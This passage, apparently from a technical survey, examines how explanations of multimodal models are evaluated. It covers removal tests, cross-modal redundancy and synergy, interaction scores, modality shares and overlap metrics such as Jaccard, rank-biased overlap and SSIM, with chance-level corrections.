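Yan and colleagues used the same placeholders in their test as in leave-one-out, ContextCite and the training of OmniTrace's head weights. They therefore treat leave-one-out and ContextCite as a practical upper bound rather than as ordinary competitors.

Suppose an answer loses 0.5 nats per token without a certain image and 0.2 without a certain passage of text. If replacing any passage with average vectors adds 1.70 nats of damage, leave-one-out with this replacement gives the passage 1.90 and the image 0.50. A removal test that also uses average vectors confirms that ranking, because the replacement adds the same damage there. With blank tokens, which add only 0.03, the passage gets 0.23 and the image ranks first.

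Testing on new questions does not solve this. Yan and colleagues scored each question with head weights fitted on other questions, so the weights could not memorise the test outcomes. But if a placeholder damages all passages in the same way, weights fitted on some questions will predict that damage on the others. OmniTrace's default version is not fully independent of the removal test either, since Yan and colleagues used the same test to choose its settings. However, choosing among a few settings leaves much less room for this effect than fitting 784 weights.

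The size of the problem is unknown. Yan and colleagues compared placeholders and found similar lifts for OmniTrace on video and audio, which suggests that the choice of placeholder matters little there. Repeating the comparison for leave-one-out would show how much of its lead depends on using the same placeholder as the test.

An independent test would hide units in a way that none of the methods used for fitting. For sound, one could compute leave-one-out scores with silence and test them with sound borrowed from other recordings, then do the reverse. If leave-one-out beats OmniTrace both times, its lead does not come from using the same replacement for scoring and testing. The test should use new questions, budgets fixed in advance, and random controls that match the selected units in number and arrangement. The borrowed sounds should also vary between trials, because replacing the whistle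 with the same barking dog every time could give the model a new reason for the woman to turn round.

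## When one modality can stand in for another

A removal test can fail a correct explanation even when the placeholder is harmless and the budget is well chosen. In the kitchen clip, the model can rely on the steam when the whistle is silenced. A test that hides only sound may therefore score a map that ranks the whistle first no higher than one that ranks a second of silence first.

Cross-modal redundancy means that either of two modalities is enough for the model to give its answer. Cross-modal synergy is the part of the output that arises only when both modalities are present. For example, neither the frames nor the soundtrack alone would help a model tell whether a sound comes from the object on screen.

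### A perfect map with the worst possible score

Ky and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a model that answers questions about images gives its answer a probability of 1 as long as it has either the image or the text. This is not far-fetched, because the wording of a question often gives the answer away. A map that marks exactly the right image patches then gets the same scores as a random map. With either map, the probability stays at 1 throughout, whether we hide the patches in order or restore them to a blank image. The deletion and insertion areas are therefore both 1, which is the worst possible value for deletion and the best possible value for insertion.

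Real models come close to this. For the question "Is there a tennis racket?", Ky and colleagues used a hand-drawn box around the racket as the explanation. When they hid that region first, the model's confidence barely dropped.

Agarwal proposed applying a keep test and a removal test to each modality separately, with the others intact. In the extreme case, where the other modalities can fully replace the one being tested, every map passes the keep test and fails the removal test. Agarwal also suggests that if removing the image changes nothing, a reliable explanation should show that the model did not use the image. This inference is unsafe because the output also stays the same when the text supplies the same information as the image. To tell the two cases apart, one can hide the text first and then remove the image. If removing the image now changes the output, the model was able to use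 it.

Information theory offers exact definitions. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. For two modalities $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an answer $Y$, *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) divides the total into redundancy $R$, information unique to each modality, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and synergy $S$:

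$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S, \qquad I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2.$$

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers. If the frames and the sound each always reveal the answer, all three mutual informations are 1 bit, so $R = 1$ and the other terms are zero. If the question is whether the sound matches the picture, each modality alone may give 0 bits while the two together give 1 bit, in which case $S = 1$.

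Subtracting the last two equations from the first gives

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) = S - R.$$

A single interaction number is therefore the difference between synergy and redundancy, and it can be zero because both are absent or because they are equal. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for splitting the information into parts that can't be negative. But the split requires an added definition of redundancy, because three equations don't determine four unknowns. The resulting quantities also describe a distribution of inputs rather than one clip.

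### Image removal and text removal disagree

Ky and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods and a random baseline twice, first by removing and restoring image patches with the question intact, then by removing and restoring words in the question with the image intact. In both rankings, a method's score was the area under its insertion curve minus the area under its deletion curve.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is the number of pairs of methods in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The overall correlation was −0.06. Nine methods form 36 pairs, so this means 17 were in the same order and 19 in the opposite order, about what two unrelated rankings would give. The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and 0.50 on MMStar, whose questions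 are meant to require the image. With so few methods, even 0.50 could be chance (p = 0.08).

Ky and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy. This is plausible, but a method could also be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words. In their results for Qwen2.5-VL, the image score of every method on every dataset lay between −0.005 and 0.008, so the image test hardly separated the methods. Redundancy would produce such flat curves, although they may also be flat because the heavily blurred patches used as placeholders kept enough of the picture. However, in the word test for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE, a random order scored −0.63, when it should score about zero. Redundancy would move that score towards zero, so some other feature of the word test must be responsible.

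### Scoring the interaction

Their alternative is to hide parts of both modalities and measure how the effects combine. Let $f(I,T)$ be the probability of the answer given image and text, with $\varnothing$ for a modality behind placeholders. The interaction has four terms:

$$J = f(I,T) - f(I,\varnothing) - f(\varnothing,T) + f(\varnothing,\varnothing).$$

Grouping the terms differently shows what $J$ measures:

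$$J = \big[f(I,T) - f(\varnothing,T)\big] - \big[f(I,\varnothing) - f(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big].$$

This is the gain from adding the image when the text is present, minus the gain from adding it when the text is missing. It is positive if each modality contributes more when the other is present, negative if they replace each other, and zero if their effects are additive.

For the frames and sound of the kitchen clip, the interaction on the log-probability scale is −0.4 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 3.0 = −1.6. Its magnitude equals the 1.6 that leave-one-out did not assign to either modality. On the probability scale, the interaction is 0.67 − 0.37 − 0.45 + 0.05 = −0.10. The interaction is negative on both scales, so redundancy dominates on both.

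Whether two modalities count as synergistic or redundant can depend on whether the interaction is measured in probabilities or log-probabilities. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither modality, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.6 with both. The interaction is +0.1 in probabilities, which indicates synergy, but −0.41 in log-probabilities, which indicates redundancy. Researchers who report synergy should therefore state which scale they used. Ky and colleagues use probabilities.

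To find the interaction between a single patch and a single word, one can average $J$ over all combinations of the other patches and words. This average is the Shapley interaction index. With about 2,000 patches and words, it is impossible to compute. Ky and colleagues instead follow the explainer's own ranking. Let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the top-ranked share $k$ of the patches and of the words. At each $k$, they compute one interaction by removing these parts from the full input and another by restoring them to the empty input:

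$$\text{syn}_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I\setminus I_k,\, T\setminus T_k) - f(I\setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T\setminus T_k) + f(I,T),$$

$$\text{syn}_{\text{ins}}(k) = f(I_k, T_k) - f(I_k,\varnothing) - f(\varnothing,T_k) + f(\varnothing,\varnothing).$$

The synergistic faithfulness score is the average of the areas under these two curves as $k$ goes from 0 to 1. Both curves always start at zero and end at $J$, so the ranking only determines how early the interaction appears.

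Each step takes three forward passes with parts removed and three with parts restored. The full and empty inputs take one pass each, so $K$ steps take $6K + 2$ passes in total, or 62 for ten steps.

Ky and colleagues checked the score against a Shapley interaction index for a smaller game with eight players. One player is the set of top-ranked patches, another is the set of top-ranked words, and the other six are mixed bundles of the remaining patches and words. Eight players have only 256 subsets, so the index can be computed exactly. On 200 image-question pairs, the rank correlation between the score and the index was 0.92, and the score took 11 seconds per pair to compute, compared with 281 for the index.

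This result supports using the shortcut to compute an interaction. It doesn't show that a larger interaction means a more faithful explanation, because both quantities use the same four terms. The correlation was also 0.90 for random rankings alone, so much of the agreement comes from differences between questions rather than between methods.

### The benchmark

The benchmark covers three datasets and three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families. CVBench, the only dataset not yet described, contains multiple-choice questions such as how many scarves are in a picture. The table shows scores averaged over the models.

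| Method | Type | RePOPE | CVBench | MMStar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | attention-based | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.102 |
| Rollout | attention-based | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.101 |
| Grad×Rollout | attention-based | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.099 |
| Input×Gradients | classical | 0.083 | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | classical | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.089 |
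| Grad-CAM | classical | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | built for vision-language models | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.081 |
| TAM | built for vision-language models | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| Random | baseline | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.073 |

Rollout follows attention weights through successive layers, and Grad×Rollout also weights them by gradients. Rollout, Grad×Rollout and AttnLRP did better than the two methods designed for vision-language models.

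The gaps between methods are small. The random baseline reaches 72% of the best score, and scores for individual questions have standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14. The attention-based group's lead is statistically clear because the datasets are large, but the ranking within the group varies by dataset. Implementation may also affect the results. Ky and colleagues ran integrated gradients with only five steps along its path and left a recommended rule out of AttnLRP because it caused numerical errors.

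TAM ranks near the bottom here, although in Kang and colleagues' tests it was about as good as AttnLRP at finding important image regions. Ky and colleagues suggest that TAM and LLaVA-CAM behave like object detectors and highlight whatever stands out. For a question about scarves, both methods put most of their weight on a bright red mat and a person's torso. TAM may also rank low because the score depends on the ranking of words as well as patches. A method that finds the right patches but ranks the words badly gets a low score, because the interaction appears only when both rankings have reached the relevant patches and words.

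### Toy models with known answers

An input can have many patches and many words, of which at most one patch and one word affect the answer. In one model, the answer has a probability of 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. In a second, either one is enough for a probability of 1. In a third, the answer depends only on the word.

In the model where either the patch or the word is enough, a ranking that puts both first scores close to −1. As soon as $k$ exceeds zero, removal gives $0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$, because the answer changes only when both are removed, and restoring gives $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. If the ranking puts them last, nothing relevant changes until the very end, and the score is close to 0. The table gives the limits for an input with very many parts.

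| Ranking | Both needed | Either is enough | Only the word matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Random order | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Evidence last | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score orders the rankings correctly when both parts are needed. When either is enough, it reverses the order, so the correct ranking scores worst. When only the word matters, it can't distinguish the rankings. That last column is Agarwal's pneumonia example, in which the model's prediction depends on the word "cough" and not on the X-ray. The score measures how well a ranking identifies synergy, so the name "faithfulness" is too broad.

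A test that removes the top patches and top words together avoids this problem. In all three toy models, its insertion area minus its deletion area is 1 for the correct ranking, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for the reverse. It requires no extra computation, since $f(I\setminus I_k, T\setminus T_k)$ and $f(I_k,T_k)$ are already among the six runs at each step. $J$ shows whether the model needs both modalities or can use either one, which this test doesn't, so it makes sense to report both measures.

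Ky and colleagues partly address the problem by choosing datasets whose creators had tried to remove questions that a model can answer from the text alone. They left out captioning because a fixed prompt such as "Describe this image" leaves little to explain in the text. The random baseline has a positive average on all three datasets, which suggests that synergy outweighs redundancy there. But they note that models can still rely on one modality in RePOPE, and the interaction could be negative on many individual questions even though the average is positive. The score is harder to justify for ordinary, unfiltered inputs.

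Hiding the words of a question differs from hiding evidence because it leaves the model without a defined task. Some of the measured synergy may reflect only that missing task. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) avoids this problem for video and audio by holding the text fixed. It decomposes $I(Y; V, A \mid T)$, the information that video $V$ and audio $A$ provide about the model's prediction $Y$ once the text $T$ is known.

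### Silencing sound and blacking out video

Experiments with the tracing method MALT show redundancy between video and audio. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* took nine models' captions of 300 videos and replayed them with the sound replaced by silence or the video replaced by black frames. MALT divides a word's logit into contributions from each source, so it can divide the change in the logit the same way. The table shows average changes for words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby". The contributions don't add up exactly to the last column because some smaller terms are left out.

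| Model | Replaced by | Audio | Video | Earlier caption words | Logit of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Silence | −0.66 | +0.69 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Black frames | +3.17 | −7.02 | +1.36 | −3.30 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | Silence | −1.62 | +0.77 | +0.17 | −1.22 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | Black frames | +3.38 | −5.96 | +1.70 | −3.73 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Silence | −0.79 | +0.47 | +0.76 | +1.20 |
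| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Black frames | +4.62 | −14.71 | +4.62 | −11.62 |

In the first row, the audio contribution fell by 0.66 and the video contribution rose by 0.69, so the logit stayed almost unchanged. In a removal test, the sound would appear to have no effect on these words. Black frames raised the audio contribution in nearly every case, and silence raised the video contribution in six of the nine models.

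The caption's earlier words can also stand in for missing evidence, because the replay keeps them. Their contribution rose in all nine models under both replacements.

The paper then checked whether a modality's original contribution had the same sign as the fall in the logit when that modality was hidden, leaving out words where either number was close to zero. For video, the signs agreed on 88–94% of words in six models and 59–77% in the other three. For audio, they agreed on 81–91% in three models, 61–65% in two, and 43–54% in the other four, which include Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and both versions of MiniCPM-o.

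The high percentages are weak evidence of accuracy, because hiding a modality usually lowers the logit. In the video test on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, always guessing that the logit falls is right for 94% of words, while MALT is right for 93%. Predicting which of the two modalities has the larger effect is harder. If the group of words where audio matters more and the group where video matters more get equal weight, always guessing the same modality scores 50%. MALT scored 76% on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 74% on VideoLLaMA2.1, but only about 50% on MiniCPM-o 4.5.

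For these three models, the paper also removed both modalities and computed two-player Shapley values. These values include the effect of removing the sound when the video is already missing and can't compensate, so they understate the sound's role less than removing the sound alone does.

| | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | VideoLLaMA2.1 | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video: sign agreement, one modality removed | 93% | 94% | 59% |
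| Video: sign agreement, Shapley value | 97% | 96% | 48% |
| Audio: sign agreement, one modality removed | 48% | 91% | 44% |
| Audio: sign agreement, Shapley value | 95% | 97% | 31% |
| Median interaction $J$, in logits | −3.43 | −3.46 | +8.73 |

On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, audio agreement rose from 48% to 95%, so the low first figure was mostly due to compensation, not to wrong signs in MALT. But the correlation between audio contributions and measured effects fell from 0.82 to 0.48, so the Shapley values match MALT's signs better and its magnitudes worse. Shapley values can't change which modality has the larger effect, because the difference between them equals the difference between the two single-removal effects. In the kitchen clip, for example, both differences are 0.2 (1.4 − 1.2 and 0.6 − 0.4).

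The interaction in the last row has the same four terms as Ky and colleagues', measured in logits. It is negative for the typical word in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and VideoLLaMA2.1, where video and audio partly replace each other. On such words, a synergy score in logits would tend to be lowest for rankings that put the evidence first.

The positive value for MiniCPM-o 4.5 is not good evidence of synergy. Hiding both modalities raised the median logit of the target word from 106.75 to 129.38, and the logit with both hidden is added when computing $J$. Silence alone also raised the average logit in both versions of MiniCPM-o, even though the audio contribution fell. So silence does not act as a neutral absence of sound in these models.

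The results were still inconclusive when faint white noise, rather than silence, replaced the sound. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the logit of words for the sound itself, such as "crying", rose by 2.98 with silence and 3.54 with noise. The logit of words that name the source rose by 1.20 with silence but fell by 2.15 with noise. The correlation between audio contributions and effects stayed near zero with both. Using raw logits may be part of the problem. If the logits of all words rise together, the probabilities don't change, so a higher logit doesn't necessarily mean that the word became more likely. Repeating the measurement with log-probabilities would show how much of the effect remains.

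### What a modality's share can show

Another approach is to measure what percentage of an answer comes from each modality. Researchers used to measure the importance of images by the accuracy a model lost without them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, point out two flaws in this method. If the model's answer is wrong both with and without the image, the loss is zero, although the model may have used the image and misread it. If the task is to say whether a caption fits a picture, a model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat under a photograph of a dog will also reject it when the photograph is missing, so the loss is again zero.

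MM-SHAP therefore uses the model's output instead of its accuracy. It estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every word token and image patch, and divides the sum of absolute values for the text by the sum for the whole input:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in I} |\phi_j|}.$$

The rest is the image's share. The number of image patches depends on the length of the text and is 16 for most examples. Among six older models, CLIP used both modalities about equally, LXMERT leaned towards the image, and the ALBEF models leaned towards the text. Earlier studies disagreed over whether such models rely more on text or images, and these results suggest that it depends on the model.

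*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extended the measure to models that generate text. It normalised the Shapley values for each generated token and averaged them over the response. On a standard set of questions about images, the text share of four models was between 85% and 97%. The text share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained their answers than when they answered. A map computed for an explanation may therefore overstate how much the model used the image to answer.

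Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the high text shares come from the models or from clues in the questions. The shares also don't show that a model ignored the picture, because the text includes the question.

Taking absolute values also makes the image's share depend on how finely one divides the image. If one patch raises the output by 0.3, another lowers it by 0.3 and a word raises it by 0.4, the image gets a share of 60%, although its contributions cancel out. Merging the two patches into one would reduce that share to zero. The share also depends on noise in the estimates, since random errors in either direction add to a sum of absolute values.

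Shares cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy. In the toy models, the patch and the word each have a Shapley value of one half both when the two are needed together and when either is enough, so the text share is 50% in both cases. The interaction $J$ is 1 when both are needed and −1 when either is enough. When only the word matters, $J$ is zero and the text share is 100%. The two measures therefore complement each other, and the same four forward passes provide both if each modality is treated as a single player.

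## Measuring how much two explanations overlap

Removal tests compare an explanation with the model, but researchers also compare explanations with each other, for example the maps from two methods, two runs of one method, or a method and a person who marked the evidence. The result is usually a single number between 0 and 1. Its meaning depends on the formula, the number of units it covers, and the score that unrelated explanations would get.

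### Sets, rankings and distances

The simplest comparison takes the $k$ highest-ranked units of each explanation, $A_k$ and $B_k$, and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either:

$$J_k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}.$$

The top-k Jaccard index is the number of units that two explanations' top-k sets share, divided by the number of distinct units in the two sets combined. For regions of an image or stretches of time, it is called intersection over union (IoU). If the two sets share $o$ units, the index equals $o/(2k-o)$, so explanations that share half of their top units score only 0.33. The index ignores the order within each set and all units outside the top k.

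Rank-biased overlap (RBO) combines all possible cuts. Let $a_k = |A_k \cap B_k|/k$ be the share of units in common at depth $k$. For two rankings of the same $n$ units,

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^{k-1} a_k + p^n.$$

The persistence $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight declines with depth. A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few ranks. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) describes rank-biased overlap as a popular way to compare search engine results, where the top of the list matters most.

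Spearman's and Kendall's correlations use the whole ranking and give the bottom as much influence as the top:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s two ranks, and $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs of units that the rankings put in the same order and in opposite orders. Both correlations run from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation squares the differences, so one large difference lowers it more than several small ones with the same total. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall's correlation for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps.

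None of these measures uses the size of the scores. Euclidean distance does:

$$\lVert \phi - \phi' \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2}.$$

The distance between two explanations ignores the order of the features and depends on the scale of their scores. Attention mass and drops in log-probability have different units, so one would have to rescale them to a common total before computing the distance.

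### One pair of rankings, many verdicts

Suppose two explanations give these scores to ten units. The second swaps the top three units with the next three and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Second explanation | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

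The last column of the next table gives the average result after randomly shuffling one explanation's scores. For the distance, it gives the root mean square instead.

| Metric | This pair | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 Jaccard | 0 | 0.20 |
| Top-5 Jaccard | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Top-6 Jaccard | 1 | 0.44 |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Spearman | 0.67 | 0 |
| Kendall | 0.60 | 0 |
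| Euclidean distance | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The explanations appear to have nothing in common if we compare only their top three units, but identical if we compare their top six. The Euclidean distance between them is small because six scores each changed by only 0.03.

The RBO of 0.68 indicates little agreement beyond chance, since random rankings average 0.65. The random average is high because two full rankings of the same ten units must share more units as the depth increases, and $p = 0.9$ puts much of the weight on the greater depths.

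Spearman's correlation can also change when Kendall's does not. If the first unit instead dropped to last place and the others each moved up one, nine pairs would still change order, so Kendall's correlation would stay at 0.60, but Spearman's would fall from 0.67 to 0.45.

### Structural similarity of heatmaps

All of these metrics treat units as a list, so moving a highlight by one pixel can count as much as moving it across the image. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two heatmaps instead:

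$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2m_1m_2 + c_1}{m_1^2 + m_2^2 + c_1}\cdot\frac{2v_{12} + c_2}{v_1 + v_2 + c_2}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two maps' mean scores in a window, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances, $v_{12}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole map is the average over all windows.

If both maps are zero throughout a window, both fractions equal 1, so the window counts as perfectly similar. Two maps that are zero in the same 90% of windows therefore score about 0.9 even if their highlights do not overlap.

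Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compared heatmaps of photographs before and after slightly changing the image. They used SSIM with 11×11-pixel windows, Spearman's correlation and the top-100 Jaccard index. These are their averages for ImageNet. LIME, the third method, works like ContextCite but hides groups of pixels.

| Method | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Top-100 Jaccard |
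|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

By SSIM, integrated gradients is twice as stable as LIME, while the other two columns show almost no difference. The Spearman values are easy to mistake for raw correlations. According to the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, the benchmark converts each correlation to $(\rho+1)/2$ so that all three metrics run from 0 to 1, and a random ordering scores 0.5. The published overall scores are the averages of the three columns, so the Spearman column must already hold the converted values. The 0.60 for integrated gradients therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21.

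### Comparing a ranking with a marked region

A set of marked units has no order, so comparing an explanation with one requires other metrics. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest point of a heatmap lies on the marked object and reports the share of hits, averaged over object categories. For seconds or passages, the same measure is the hit rate of the top unit. Both measures ignore everything except the maximum. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses an extended pointing game that counts all relevant points, because earlier researchers had found the original too forgiving.

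F1 compares a selected set $S$ with the marked set $E$. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected units that are marked) and recall (the share of marked units that are selected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|S \cap E|}{|S| + |E|} = \frac{2J}{1+J},$$

where $J$ is the IoU of the two sets. F1 and IoU therefore always put selections in the same order. AUROC, the probability that a marked unit outranks an unmarked one, needs no cut:

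$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|E|\,|U|}\sum_{i \in E}\sum_{j \in U} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j],$$

where $s_i$ is the score of unit $i$, $U$ is the set of unmarked units, and ties count one half.

Suppose a person marks units 1 and 2 in the ten-unit example.

| Metric | First explanation | Second explanation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of the top unit | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| F1 of the top three | 0.80 | 0 | 0.24 |
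| AUROC | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The second explanation has an AUROC above chance even though its top three units are all wrong. F1 has a different weakness, since selecting all ten units would score 0.33, which is higher than selecting three at random would score on average.

### Chance levels

If two explanations each select $k$ of $n$ units at random, they share $k^2/n$ on average, so their IoU is about

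$$\frac{k^2/n}{2k - k^2/n} = \frac{k}{2n-k}.$$

The IoU expected by chance is 0.11 when each explanation selects 20 of 100 units, 0.33 when each selects 50 and 0.67 when each selects 80. An IoU of 0.33 is therefore three times the chance level at a budget of 20% but no better than chance at 50%. For this reason, *Regularized Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2018) uses the expected Jaccard index of random subsets as its reference. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports overlap at four budgets from 5% to 25%, which shows whether a result depends on the budget. Each budget still needs its own reference.

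Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, object that some readers treat 0.5 as a natural midpoint. For the top 20 of 512 positions, the chance level is 0.020. They correct a score $s$ for its chance level $\pi$ with

$$\frac{s - \pi}{1 - \pi},$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. An IoU of 0.33 becomes 0.25 at a budget of 20% and 0 at 50%.

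Kuncheva's index, which *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists among the most widely accepted measures of its kind, applies the same correction to the share of units in common, $o/k$:

$$\text{KI} = \frac{on - k^2}{k(n-k)}.$$

In the ten-unit example, the chance-corrected overlap is −0.43 for the top three units, 0.60 for the top five and 1 for the top six. The disagreement between budgets is therefore real and remains after correcting for chance.

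The overlap expected by chance also depends on the length of the marked region. Han and Kim studied models that read stretches of 512 DNA letters, in which a protein binds to a short pattern. If an explanation picks a random window as long as the pattern, $L$ letters out of $N$, the expected overlap is $L/(N-L+1)$. This is 0.038 for a pattern of 19 letters and 0.020 for one of 10. The expected overlap varied by a factor of 3.6 across 268 proteins, so the same raw overlap could be a better result for one protein than for another.

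Position can raise the chance level further. For the 19-letter pattern, the chance level rose from 0.038 to 0.070 once Han and Kim accounted for patterns tending to lie near the middle of the window. Photographs have a similar bias. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% in the original pointing game on one dataset and 27.7% on another. On the first dataset, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% with one of the networks, slightly worse than always pointing at the centre.

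### What raises or lowers overlap

Tied scores can inflate the measured overlap between two explanations. Suppose that, out of ten units, one explanation gives all its weight to unit 10 and another gives all its weight to unit 9. If the software breaks ties by position, both explanations also include units 1 to 4 in their top five, so they share four of five. With random tie-breaking they share about 2.5, as two random selections would. Corsi and Urbano found the same inflation when they broke ties between search results by document number. One remedy in their paper averages the overlap over all possible orders of the tied items, which suits comparing a ranking with a reference. Another corrects for the information lost to ties and suits comparing two rankings of equal standing. Both treat a tie as uncertainty about the order, whereas the original treatment of ties in RBO assumed that tied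 items really occupy the same rank.

Scores that are near zero but not tied can instead lower rank correlations. If two explanations of 40 units rank the four that matter first, in the same order, and put the other 36 in unrelated random orders, the top-4 Jaccard index is 1. But Spearman's correlation averages only 0.27 and Kendall's 0.19, because most of the ranked units don't matter. Setting $k$ above four would add noise to the Jaccard index too. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) estimates how far down a ranking remains reliable, given the random variation in the scores. That depth is a natural upper limit for $k$.

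Smooth heatmaps overlap more by chance than scattered ones. In the kitchen clip, four random seconds have an average IoU of 0.12 with the stretch from 12 to 16 seconds, while four consecutive seconds chosen at random average 0.19. The effect can be much larger for images. For the networks in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark, Grad-CAM computes only a 7×7 grid and enlarges it to 224×224 pixels. They suggest that this coarse grid absorbs small changes, which would help explain Grad-CAM's high SSIM and Spearman values. Two random 7×7 maps peak in the same cell once in 49 times, so their top-100 Jaccard index could average up to 0.02. If the top 100 values were instead scattered at random among the 150,528 in each map, the index would average about 0.0003.

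The Jaccard index also counts only exact matches. If one map selects only second 12 and another selects only second 13, their overlap is zero, even though the two seconds may show the same scene. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that account for such similarity. Across all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, these measures differed strongly from the unadjusted measure. The only adjusted measure without a correction for chance also differed strongly from all the others.

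Units with signed scores can be ranked by absolute value or by signed value. Suppose one explanation gives the whistle +0.3 and another gives it −0.3. Ranking by absolute value puts the whistle in the same place in both, even though it supports the answer in one and opposes it in the other. Ranking by signed value puts a unit that strongly opposes the answer below units that have no effect. Euclidean distance keeps the sign and gives 0.6 for the whistle. Attention mass is never negative, so researchers who compare it with a signed map should state which convention they use.

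Unit size can affect both the overlap score and the overlap expected by chance. Suppose two explanations of a document select the same 500-token image, and each also selects a different 40-token passage. Their IoU is 0.33 when counted in units and 0.86 when counted in tokens. Two methods that both favour large units will also agree more than random selections do, even if neither identifies the evidence.

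### Building a random reference

A closed formula can't account for all these effects, so it is safer to measure the chance level by putting random explanations through the same procedure. Han and Kim (2026) did this for heart ultrasound videos in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*. They generated random maps, then thresholded and scored them on the same 7×7 grid as the real ones, rather than making the usual assumption that a random map overlaps a marked heart chamber in proportion to the chamber's area. The chance level was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose hearts take up less of the grid.

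Yan and colleagues compared one-second with four-second video units and measured an overlap of 0.15 between random selections, whereas the formula for equal-sized random selections gives 0.11. Correcting for the measured overlap lowers their IoU from 0.50 to 0.41.

The random explanations should share every property of the real ones except the information being tested. Shuffling scores among units keeps their magnitudes, signs and ties but destroys smoothness. If units differ in size, one can shuffle only among those of similar size. For sound or video, shifting one map in time by a random amount, with the end wrapping round to the start, keeps it smooth. A map from the same method for a different clip is a stricter reference, because it also keeps any general tendency for the middle or opening seconds to score highly.

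### The Dirichlet and Mallows references

Random explanations are a weak baseline for comparing two runs of the same method on the same input. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) built two reference models, one for scores and one for rankings, to test whether such runs differ by more than a moderate disturbance would cause.

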